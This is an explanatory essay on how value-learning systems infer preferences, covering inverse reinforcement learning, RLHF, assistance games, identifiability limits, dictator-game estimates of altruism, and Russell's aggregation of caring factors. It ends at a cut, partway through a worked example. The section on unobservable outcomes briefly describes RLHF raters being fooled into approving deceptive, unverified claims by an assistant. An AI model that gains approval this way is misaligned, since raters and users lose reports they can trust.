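# Which preferences a value-learning system should satisfy: self-regarding, other-regarding and unobservable

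## How machines learn what people want, and what people's preferences are about

Value learning means inferring what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings and statements, so that a machine can act on it. Social networks do a simple version when they use a person's past clicks to pick the next post. Chatbot developers do another when they pay people to compare pairs of answers and then train the chatbot to produce the kind people prefer. A system's target is the set of preferences its designers mean it to satisfy. The target can differ from the evidence, since clicks are evidence of what people want, but few people would say they want the clicks themselves.

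People want things for themselves, but they also want a friend to prosper or a rival to fail, and some want a species to survive on an island they will never visit. Whether a machine can learn all these kinds of wants is a separate question from whether it should act on all of them. Both questions depend on what a preference is and how existing methods infer one.

### Preferences and complete futures

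A preference is a comparison between outcomes. Someone might rank an evening with noodles for dinner above an evening with soup. A utility function turns a ranking of this kind into numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. The ranking comes first. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in its entry on preferences, Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 treated preference as the basic notion and constructed utility to reflect it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms include transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. A person who satisfies the axioms ranks gambles, or "lotteries", by their expected utility,

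$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,U(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of outcome $x_i$. The zero point and the unit of $U$ are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Utility in this sense does not measure pleasure, so a woman can assign a high utility to the survival of a forest and feel nothing at all when it survives.

Economists paired this theory with a method of inferring people's preferences from their choices ("revealed preferences"). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine-learning researchers adopted both the theory and the method. Most methods in machine learning treat a person as approximately maximising some reward or utility function, and then try to infer that function from the person's behaviour.

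Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) builds a general proposal for AI on this base. In what Russell calls the standard model, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Outside artificial settings such as board games, designers can rarely specify the objective completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue the flawed version. Russell proposes that machines instead pursue people's own objectives, which he defines as "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures", while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Machines would learn about these preferences from human behaviour, including choices, inaction, commands, requests and even the artifacts and social structures people have made.

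A complete future is the whole course of the world, not just the part one person lives through. Russell's definition therefore includes preferences about strangers and about places the holder never sees. It also includes preferences most people would call vicious, and he lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the open problems. Other writers would choose a different target, such as a person's instructions, intentions, idealised preferences or interests. Gabriel (2020) distinguishes these in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*.

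### Three methods of inference

**Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL)** starts from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and a program finds behaviour that earns a high total. IRL runs the other way, from observed behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Early researchers assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Many now assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the common form of this assumption, the softmax or Boltzmann rule:

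$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha\, EU(s,a)}$$

Here $EU(s,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At $\alpha = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. If noodles are worth 2 to her and soup 1, she orders noodles 73% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\alpha = 3$. To learn from her orders, a program applies the rule in reverse. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate utility function $U$ and updates by Bayes' theorem, $P(U \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid U)\,P(U)$, which raises the probability of functions under which her orders were likely.

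**Reward models fitted to comparisons** need no demonstration, which helps when people can recognise the desired behaviour but not perform it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They fitted a neural network to the answers and trained the robot or game player on the network's scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

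Developers of language models use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write for two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

This is the softmax rule with two options. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Developers choose the reward function $r$ that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. They then train the language model to maximise $r$, minus a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, training can exploit weaknesses in the reward model and leave the answers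 no better.

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. It also assumes that people's preferences are transitive, that everything can be scored on a single scale, and that annotators do not differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that real data often violate them. The last assumption matters a good deal for preferences about other people, since two annotators who each want their own side to win will give opposite answers to the same comparison.

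**Assistance games** put the person and the machine into one problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from two faults in plain IRL. A robot that learned a person's reward function and adopted it as its own would, on watching her each morning, come to want coffee. And a person who knows that a robot is learning from her has reason to teach, which an efficient solitary coffee-maker does not do. In their game a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. Both aim to maximise

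$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

the expected total of their shared reward over time, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as the human acts.

One of their examples shows what difference the shared game makes. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose her $\theta$ is 0.52, so she likes paperclips very slightly more. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. A robot that began with every value of $\theta$ equally likely, and that assumes she is only maximising the value of her own two items, then estimates $\theta$ at 0.75 on average and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes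 one of each to signal that she is close to indifferent, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 from the robot's.

For years researchers could solve such games only in toy settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved one in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$. Players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They left training language models this way to future work. All the goals in the game are arrangements of blocks in a world that both players can see, and none affects anyone else's life.

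### Why behaviour leaves preferences open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described a problem they called degeneracy: any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every action is then equally good. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change the ranking of outcomes. But a woman who takes the same bus every day may be going to visit her brother in hospital or to buy bread at the bakery next door, and a machine meant to help her has to distinguish the two. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people can have several different reasons for doing the same thing. More data of the same sort will not help, because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch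 (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the reward stays undetermined even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

A different kind of evidence can help. If the bakery closes and she still takes the bus, the bakery explanation becomes less likely. Cao and colleagues showed that observing someone in several environments narrows the set of possible rewards, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) similarly argues for combining different kinds of data.

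All of this assumes that the learner knows how the person gets from wants to actions. Evans and colleagues show how much the inferred preferences depend on this assumption. In one of their examples, an agent eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that the agent prefers donuts. Given the same visits, a model that allows for temptation, where people overvalue nearby pleasures, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

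A machine cannot learn the weaknesses from behaviour alone, as Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner contains all her rationality and biases, and turns the reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what she does in every situation. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with her policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They first show that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof takes $p$ to be the planner that outputs $\pi$ no matter what reward function it receives.

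The natural reply is that such planners are contrived, and that a sensible learner would favour simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and found three absurd explanations that are about as short as any:

- she has no preferences at all, and a planner that ignores preferences produces her behaviour;
- she wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly;
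- she wants, at each moment, to avoid exactly what she does, and chooses perfectly badly.

Applying $p$ to $R$ in any compatible pair gives $\pi$, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$. Each absurd pair consists of $\pi$ and a few extra lines of code, so its length is close to the minimum.

The true explanation also has an opposite of almost the same length. If $(p,R)$ is compatible with a person's behavior, so is $(-p,-R)$, which adds only two minus signs. In this second explanation, the person has the opposite preferences and pursues them in the opposite way. The softmax rule has the same symmetry, since reversing the signs of both $\alpha$ and $U$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. A preference for simplicity therefore gives a machine no basis for deciding whether a woman who orders noodles loves or hates them.

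The proofs have acknowledged limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the proofs assume a "reasonable" language, a notion that nobody has made fully precise. The claim that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported by the complexity of known human biases. The result about opposite preferences does not depend on that conjecture and is enough by itself to rule out simplicity as a guide. Observing the person in more environments helps with ordinary degeneracy but not here, because the theorems already assume that the learner knows the person's entire policy.

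Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is making a mistake. The softmax and Bradley-Terry formulas express assumptions of this kind mathematically. Asking people what they want also requires an assumption, because speaking is a kind of behaviour and the learner can use the answers only if people mostly mean what they say. Every inferred preference therefore rests partly on a premise that no amount of behavioural data could confirm, though this does not make value learning hopeless.

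### Sorting preferences

People have preferences about many kinds of things. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man named Marty, who may prefer that Apple's stock double in value or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. It helps to sort preferences by whose life they are about, whether the person who holds them will see the outcome, and whether the situation has arisen. For example, a woman called Ruth has four preferences. She wants noodles tonight. She wants her brother to be in good health. She wants a forest on another continent, which she will never visit, to stay standing. And if a new disease ever appears, she wants nurses to get the vaccine first.

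| Ruth's preference | Whose life is it about? | Will she see the outcome? | Has the situation arisen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles for dinner | Her own | Yes | Yes |
| Her brother's health | Her brother's | Partly | Yes |
| The forest left standing | No particular person's | No | Yes |
| Nurses first in line for a vaccine | Other people's | Perhaps, if the disease comes | No |

Ruth's preference about dinner is self-regarding, and her preference about her brother is other-regarding. Other-regarding preferences can concern how people fare or what they do, so they include Ruth's wish that her brother would give up motorcycling, and would also include a wish that a former colleague should fail. Ruth's caring factor for her brother is the weight she gives his well-being, and it would be negative if she wanted him to do badly. Her preference about the forest fits neither label well if she values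 the forest for its own sake and not for the people who live near it.

The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. Ruth may want her friends not to mock her behind her back. This preference is about her own life, but she may never learn whether it was satisfied. Her wish about the vaccine concerns a hypothetical situation, but if the disease arrived, she could read in the newspaper who got the first doses.

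### Three senses of "unobservable"

Writers on value learning call preferences or outcomes unobservable for different reasons, and each creates its own difficulty.

People may care about outcomes they **do not see**, as Ruth cares about the forest. There may still be plenty of evidence of her preference, because she may donate every year to protect the trees, and a machine with satellite images could check on them better than she can. She observes her brother's health only in part. She sees his face and hears what he tells her, but his pain is a latent variable, which she infers and never perceives. The difficulty is in saying whether the state of the forest or her belief about it would satisfy her.

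An outcome may be **unseen by the learner or the rater**. Suppose an assistant tells Ruth that it has booked her brother a scan, and a paid rater reads the conversation. The rater can see that the message is polite and confident, but not whether the clinic has any record of the booking. The formalism has the same gap, because Christiano and colleagues define reward on observations and actions, so a fact that affects neither cannot change the score. Laidlaw and colleagues list as a drawback of RLHF that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful actions, which rewards deception. This problem can affect any of Ruth's preferences, even the one about dinner, because the rater never tastes the noodles she eats.

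Lastly, a preference may be **never expressed in any choice**. Ruth has had no occasion to act on her view about nurses and a vaccine, and may never have one. Preferences about real situations can also go unexpressed. Evans and colleagues describe a diner in a town with a noodle shop. If the diner believes the shop is closed, they walk the same route whether they love noodles or are indifferent to them. Even a complete record of the diner's actions would not show whether they like noodles, although they would be able to taste the noodles if they ate them. Some preferences about hypothetical situations do show up in choices, as when someone signs a document refusing a treatment she may never need.

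## Inferring from choices how much people care about others

A caring factor is easiest to infer when helping someone means giving something up. If Ruth gives up a weekend to drive her brother to hospital, his welfare seems to be worth at least a weekend to her. Everyday choices rarely involve such a clear trade-off, so researchers use an experiment called the dictator game. One person decides what she and another person will each receive, and the other person cannot bargain or retaliate within the game. In the binary version, she picks between two fixed splits, such as 4 points for herself and 1 for the other person, or 3 for herself and 4 for the other.

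Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used this game to study how people work out each other's motives. A machine could make the same calculation. It needs a utility function that covers both people's payoffs, and a simple form of theirs is

$$U(x,y) = w_{\text{own}}\,x + w_{\text{other}}\,y - e\,\max(y-x,0) - g\,\max(x-y,0),$$

where $x$ is the chooser's payoff and $y$ the other person's. The weight $w_{\text{other}}$ is a caring factor, measured in points instead of well-being. The weight $e$ is envy, a dislike of being behind, and $g$ is a dislike of being ahead. Economists call $g$ "guilt", although it requires no belief that one has done anything wrong. The fuller versions also raise payoffs and gaps to powers, so that a gap of four points can matter more or less than four times as much as a gap of one.

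### From choices to weights

The learner begins with a prior probability for each possible set of weights. Stanley and colleagues use a bell curve for each weight, centred on what an observer expects of a stranger. The softmax rule then gives the likelihood, the chance that someone with weights $\theta$ would choose split $A$ over split $B$. With two options, it depends only on the difference between their utilities:

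$$P(A \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[U_\theta(A) - U_\theta(B)]/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choices are. Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the likelihood into a posterior, which becomes the prior for the next choice.

Suppose a learner assigns probability 1/3 to each of three caring factors that Ruth might have for a stranger. It assumes that her weight on her own payoff is 1, that she has no envy or guilt, and that $\tau = 1$. Ruth chooses 3 for herself and 4 for the stranger over 4 for herself and 1 for the stranger. Later she makes the same choice.

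| Caring factor | Prior | Chance of this choice | After one choice | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (spiteful) | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 (kind) | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Some choices are more informative than others. If both options give 3 points to each person, the choice reveals nothing about how much the chooser cares about the other person. If one option is better for both people, selfish and kind choosers will usually take it, so choosing it is mostly evidence against spite.

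Stanley and colleagues tested the procedure on 945 pairs of simulated choosers and observers. After 24 choices, the correlation between the observers' estimates and the choosers' true caring factors was 0.89. Toward the end of the series, the correlation was about 0.94 for the steadiest third of choosers and 0.82 for the most erratic third.

### Different motives behind the same choices

These simulated choosers had no envy or guilt. Adding those motives makes inference harder, because a person can refuse to help someone out of indifference or out of envy. Collins, in *Distribution*, an online text on behavioural economics, shows how to rewrite dislike of inequality as a direct weight on each person's payoff. Applied to the function above, the rewriting gives:

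- when the chooser is behind, a total weight of $w_{\text{own}} + e$ on her own payoff and $w_{\text{other}} - e$ on the other person's;
- when she is ahead, $w_{\text{own}} - g$ on her own payoff and $w_{\text{other}} + g$ on the other person's.

Take three people, Ana, Ben and Carla.

| | Own | Other | Envy | Guilt | Total weights when behind (own, other) | Total weights when ahead (own, other) |
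|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3, 0.2 | 1, 0.5 |
| Ben | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.3, 0.2 | 1.3, 0.2 |
| Carla | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3, 0.2 | 1, 0.5 |

Ana cares a good deal about the other person but is envious. Ben cares less and has no envy. They choose identically whenever the other person gets more than they do. For example, if the options are 2 for themselves and 6 for the other person, or 3 for themselves and 4 for the other person, both Ana and Ben value the first split at 3.8 and the second at 4.7. A learner could watch thousands of such choices without finding out which of them is envious.

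We can tell Ana and Ben apart by the choices they make when they have more points than the other person. Suppose each can choose between 10 points with 2 for the other person and 9 points with 5 for the other person. Ana values these splits at 11 and 11.5, so at $\tau = 1$ she takes the more generous one 62% of the time. Ben values them at 13.4 and 12.7, so he takes the more generous one 33% of the time.

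This works only if the learner already knows that neither of them feels guilt. Carla has Ben's caring factor and no envy, but she feels guilt, a dislike of being ahead, and she always chooses as Ana does. Adding an amount to anyone's own weight and guilt, and subtracting the same amount from their caring factor and envy, leaves all their choices unchanged. With linear payoffs, the function has four weights but choices between splits determine at most three numbers, so Stanley and colleagues go too far when they write that splitting dislike of inequality into envy and guilt makes the two separately identifiable.

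An earlier, related paper, *How not to extend models of inequality aversion* (Engelmann, 2012), examined several researchers' attempts to improve these models by adding a concern for the total payoff. It showed that the addition is equivalent to a simpler change with no extra parameter when the number of players is fixed, and yields implausible predictions when the number varies.

The function that Stanley and colleagues finally preferred avoids the problem by giving separate exponents to own payoffs, others' payoffs and inequality. A learner that separates envy from low concern in this way relies on the curve it assumes for each motive. The distinction matters to anyone who wants a machine to disregard envy, because removing envy would change how the machine treats Ana but not Carla, even though the two women would make the same choices between splits.

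The classic dictator game, in which a person divides a fixed sum, reveals even less. Each point she hands over raises the other person's payoff by one and, while she is ahead, narrows the gap by two. A guilt weight of 0.3 therefore has the same effect as a caring factor of 0.6. If she puts a weight of 1 on her own payoff, she values a split of 8 and 2 at 0.8 more than a split of 6 and 4 in either case. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to let the total change. If the options are 8 and 2 or 7 and 4, a person with the caring factor prefers the second split (9.4 to 9.2), while a person with the guilt weight prefers the first (6.2 to 6.1).

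### How people weigh a stranger's payoff

In the first of two experiments by Stanley and colleagues, 83 people watched four computer characters choose between splits and predicted what each would do next. One character maximised the total payoff, one maximised its own, one tried to get ahead, and one lowered its own payoff. The researchers scored models by how improbable they made the participants' predictions, so lower scores are better. Their Bayesian model scored 5,811. Giving every prediction a 50% chance would have scored about 9,200, and versions of the model that never learned, or that used only the latest choice, did worse than that. The best of more than 15,000 models in which observers sort others into a few types scored about 8,470. In this task, at least, people seem to place others on a scale of selfishness and kindness instead of sorting them into types.

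In the second experiment, 73 undergraduates met online in groups of four to eight and took turns choosing and predicting. Each choice involved four payoffs, each a random whole number from 1 to 5, so there were $5^4 = 625$ possible choices. Each student gave about 120 responses, with eight seconds for each. Because the same students chose and predicted, Stanley and colleagues could compare what people wanted with what they expected others to want. Predictions stayed private, so nobody could use them to send a signal.

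The researchers then compared 526 utility functions, built by switching 17 features on and off. They ranked the functions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a close fit and few parameters. The top-ranked function had the four weights and three exponents. It scored 17 points better than the next one, and a difference of 10 is commonly considered decisive. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's well-known 1999 model of inequality aversion, which has no caring factor, came 292nd, more than 2,100 points behind.

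The ranking is less decisive than these margins suggest. Stanley and colleagues fitted separate weights to each student, but the penalty counts the seven parameters only once. If it had counted them once for each of the 73 students, a two-parameter function with a caring factor, one exponent and no envy or guilt would have ranked above the winner. When the researchers assigned each student whichever of two functions fitted better, 37 of the 73 got the second, which measures payoffs as gains and losses from the midpoint of 3. The weights below are therefore estimates that assume one plausible description of how people choose.

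| Average weight | Choosers' own preferences | What predictors expected at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Stanley and colleagues report that people weigh their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. That figure is the average ratio for 30 of the 73 choosers, after the researchers excluded people with a negative weight on either payoff. A few people who give strangers very little weight can raise such an average a lot. If three people weigh their own payoffs 1, 2 and 24 times as heavily as a stranger's, the average is 9, though two of them are fairly generous. The same 30 choosers put an average share of 0.755 of the weight on their own payoff, which implies a ratio of about three to one. The average weights of all 73 choosers imply more than fourteen to one. Any of these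 ratios would be defensible for a machine that needed a single number for how much people care about strangers.

Aversion to being ahead (guilt) was stronger than aversion to being behind (envy) in 68% of choosers. Predictors expected the opposite, in line with most earlier research. Stanley and colleagues think earlier studies missed guilt partly because they used fixed sums or left out a caring factor. However, the comparison depends on the assumed exponents, because with linear payoffs one can raise the guilt parameter and lower the envy parameter without changing any choice.

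The total weights from the previous example do not have this problem. If one ignores the exponents, the average chooser who was ahead put a weight of 0.42 on her own payoff and 0.30 on the other person's. When she was behind, the weights were 0.69 and 0.03. Stanley and colleagues call this pattern conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others to one's own level but no further. Predictors underestimated the weight that people who were ahead put on the other person's payoff, expecting it to be only 0.11.

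**Antisocial preferences.** A third of choosers had a negative caring factor, and 11% had a negative weight on their own payoff. Stanley and colleagues conclude that malice toward strangers is more common than earlier studies found. They accept that some of this malice may be strategic, since punishing someone can benefit the punisher if the two will meet again, but they argue that strategy cannot explain why some people lower their own payoffs.

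There are other reasons for caution about the one-third figure. When the researchers simulated choosers with the students' fitted weights and re-estimated those weights, the caring factors came out too low by about 0.05 on average. That error is as large as the average caring factor, so some of the apparently spiteful choosers may have been close to indifferent. A negative caring factor also need not lead to harmful choices, because someone with enough guilt will still help people who have less. Finally, the students took part for course credit and divided points, and people may be more willing to take points from a stranger than to take money. Some students may also have misread the screen in the eight seconds they had.

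### Motives that resemble concern

Even a perfect estimate of $w_{\text{other}}$ would describe how someone chooses between outcomes, and people also care about what they did to bring an outcome about. The economist James Andreoni gave the name **warm glow** to the satisfaction that people take in the act of giving. Suppose Ruth puts a weight $w$ on a stranger's payoff and an extra weight $k$ on whatever part of it came from her. If the stranger starts with $y_0$ and she gives $z$, her concern is worth

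$$w(y_0 + z) + kz = wy_0 + (w+k)z.$$

Her gifts reveal only the sum $w + k$. An experimenter could separate the two by letting her choose between giving the stranger 2 points herself and having someone else give 3, and charging her the same amount either way. She will choose the 3 points if she cares only about the stranger, but will give the 2 points herself if $k$ is more than half of $w$. A machine that treated warm glow as concern might send the stranger money on Ruth's behalf without telling her, which would give her little of what she wanted.

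How much people give also depends on the options they have. John List (2007) and Nicholas Bardsley (2008) let dictators take money from the other person as well as give it, and most of the giving disappeared. This is hard to explain with a fixed caring factor, because a gift is worth just as much to the recipient when the dictator could also take money. Edward Lazear and colleagues (2012) let people avoid the game altogether, and about half did, including some who would otherwise have given a lot. Those people seem to give because refusing a request feels bad, and they might thank an assistant for keeping such requests away.

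People can also be generous for the sake of their reputation. Stanley and colleagues told students how likely they were to meet each partner again, and acknowledge that this may have made the students more cooperative than they would have been in a single meeting. The problem is worse outside the laboratory, where most of the people we help know who helped them. A learner can look for choices that nobody else will find out about, but such choices leave fewer records.

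People also **avoid learning about harm** that they would feel obliged to prevent. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) demonstrated this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. They first had dictators choose between 6 dollars with 1 for the other person, and 5 dollars each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, dictators saw their own payoffs, which were unchanged, but not the other person's. Half the time the other person's payoffs were also unchanged, and half the time they were swapped, so that the 6-dollar option was better for both. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. More than four in ten did not click. Of all the dictators whose hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split.

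No caring factor accounts for both results. With a weight of 1 on her own payoff and no guilt, a dictator prefers the equal split if $5 + 5w > 6 + w$, that is, if $w > 0.25$. But anyone with such a $w$ should click, since the information is free and might change her choice. Evidently, many people act kindly when they know how their choice affects the other person, but would prefer not to know. A learner trained only on the first version would overestimate how much they care about the other person's payoff, and might then infer that they want to hear about every harm they could prevent.

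### Machines that infer social motives

Researchers have built caring factors into programs that watch behaviour more complicated than a choice between two splits. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), modelled how people recognise that one character is helping or hindering another. They gave the helper or hinderer $j$ the reward

$$R_j = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[R_i] - \text{cost of } j\text{'s action},$$

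where $R_i$ is the reward of the other character. A positive $\rho$ means that $j$ helps and a negative one that $j$ hinders. The program does not know what either character wants, so it infers both goals together. It calculates how each character would act under each combination of goals and uses Bayes' theorem to find the combinations that best explain the movements.

Twenty adults watched short animations of a large and a small character in a maze with a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. At several points they judged whether the large character was heading for one of the objects, helping the small character or hindering it. The program's probabilities correlated with their judgments at 0.83 overall. A rival program that used only visual cues, such as the distance between the characters, reached 0.77 overall but was much worse at telling helping from hindering, where its correlation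 was 0.44 compared with 0.73 for the first program.

When the large character pushed the small one toward a flower it had almost reached, viewers saw this as helping but the program did not, because the push took effort and achieved almost nothing. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help even when they expect the attempt to fail, which their formula does not predict. The animated characters had no real motives, so the experiment shows that the program's judgments of behaviour are similar to people's, but cannot show that either are correct.

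Engineers of automated cars took up the same idea under the name of social value orientation, a measure that psychologists use for how people divide rewards between themselves and others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, wrote a driver's utility as

$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\,r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\,r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is the driver's own reward and $r_2$ the other driver's. An angle of 0° means pure self-interest, 45° equal weight on both drivers, and −45° a wish to come out ahead. The tangent of the angle is the caring factor relative to the weight on oneself, so a driver who weighs her own reward nine times as heavily has an angle of about 6°. The car predicts how the other driver would move at each angle and compares the predictions with what the driver does.

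Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on a highway in the United States. A model of selfish drivers predicted positions with 5% less error than a method that treated other cars as moving obstacles. The reduction was 18% when each driver was given the best fixed angle, and 25% when the angle could change from moment to moment. In one merge, a driver's estimated angle started out selfish, rose as the driver dropped back to make room, and fell again once the other car had merged. The driver's concern for a stranger probably didn't come and go within a few seconds, so the angle can predict what a driver will do without measuring how much she cares. The estimates were also unreliable when the cars had little effect on each other, because then any angle predicts nearly the same driving.

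Researchers on automated driving still use the measure, and a survey of the field, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), regards it as a significant improvement on models of purely selfish or competitive drivers. However, *SocialDriveGen* (2025) points out that a single scale does not separate selfish drivers from reckless ones, who care little about anyone's safety, including their own. It adds that drivers usually cannot see where others are trying to go, so they can care only about what they can guess, such as the other driver's safety and comfort.

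The design of a task can also hide motives. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes a measurement of the angle in encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. No competitive values appeared, because nobody in the task could gain by making the other person worse off. We therefore can't infer from their absence whether the participants were competitive people.

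Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied when a learner can separate someone's caring factor, $\lambda$, from her own tastes. In their model, each agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus $\lambda$ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. Watching a single group is generally not enough to separate the two. A cook who keeps blocking the stove may dislike her partner, or may like standing there. If she stops when she works with someone who has no interest in the stove, dislike becomes the better explanation. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that a learner can recover $\lambda$ exactly, and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if it sees every agent in two groups that put the agent in sufficiently different situations. The proof assumes that the learner has a complete record of the agents' behavior,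 and that the agents respond to one another according to a version of the softmax rule.

They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks, who worked two at a time. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in the estimated caring factors was 0.008 when the learner had data from all three pairings and 0.076 when it had data from only one. The errors for the cooks' own tastes were 0.016 and 0.225. The researchers then used the estimates to build an artificial partner that would give a cook's interests any weight they chose. With estimates from all the pairings, the partner behaved almost exactly as intended. With estimates from an older method that used one pairing, making the partner more altruistic did not help the cook and sometimes left the cook worse off, because the estimates of what the cook wanted were wrong.

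The result does not apply directly to people. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, which is reasonable for old friends but not for drivers on a highway. Their agents have no envy or guilt, so the confusion between Ana and Carla never arises. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that each agent cares equally about everyone it meets, but Ruth would do far more for her brother than for a stranger.

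## Adding up preferences when people care about one another

Suppose a machine has learned everyone's caring factors without error. It still needs a rule for acting on them when it serves several people at once. The simplest rule is to add up everyone's utility and choose whatever makes the total largest. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, examines this rule with two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a level of intrinsic well-being, $w_A$ or $w_B$, which covers things like warmth, food and safety. Alice's caring factor for Bob is $C_{AB}$, and Bob's for Alice is $C_{BA}$. Their utilities are

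$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B, \qquad U_B = w_B + C_{BA}\,w_A.$$

Collecting the terms gives the total that the machine maximises:

$$U_A + U_B = (1 + C_{BA})\,w_A + (1 + C_{AB})\,w_B.$$

The weight on Alice's well-being depends on how much Bob cares about her, not on how much she cares about him. Caring changes what the machine does only when one person cares more than the other. If both caring factors are 0.5, for example, both weights are 1.5, and the machine does what it would do for two selfish people.

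### Sharing 13 units

Let Alice and Bob share 13 units of some resource, and let each person's well-being be the square root of what they receive, so that each extra unit does less good than the one before. Alice is selfish and Bob's caring factor is 0.5. If Alice gets $a$ units and Bob gets $b$, the machine maximises $1.5\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. At the best split, moving a sliver of the resource in either direction makes no difference to the total, so

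$$\frac{1.5}{2\sqrt{a}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{b}}, \qquad \text{which gives } a = 2.25\,b.$$

Alice gets 9 units and Bob gets 4. A machine that counted only self-regarding preferences would give them 6.5 each.

Russell expects some readers to find it unfair that Bob ends up with less because he is nicer. He answers that Bob may still be happier than Alice, and here Bob's total utility is 3.5 to her 3. If Bob resented the gap, his utility would need an extra term for resentment. In the simple model without that term, Russell writes, Bob would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, "since that would reduce his overall happiness".

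In this example the transfer would make Bob happier.

| Alice's units | Bob's units | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (the machine's choice) | 4 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 6.50 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.83 | 3.65 | 6.48 |
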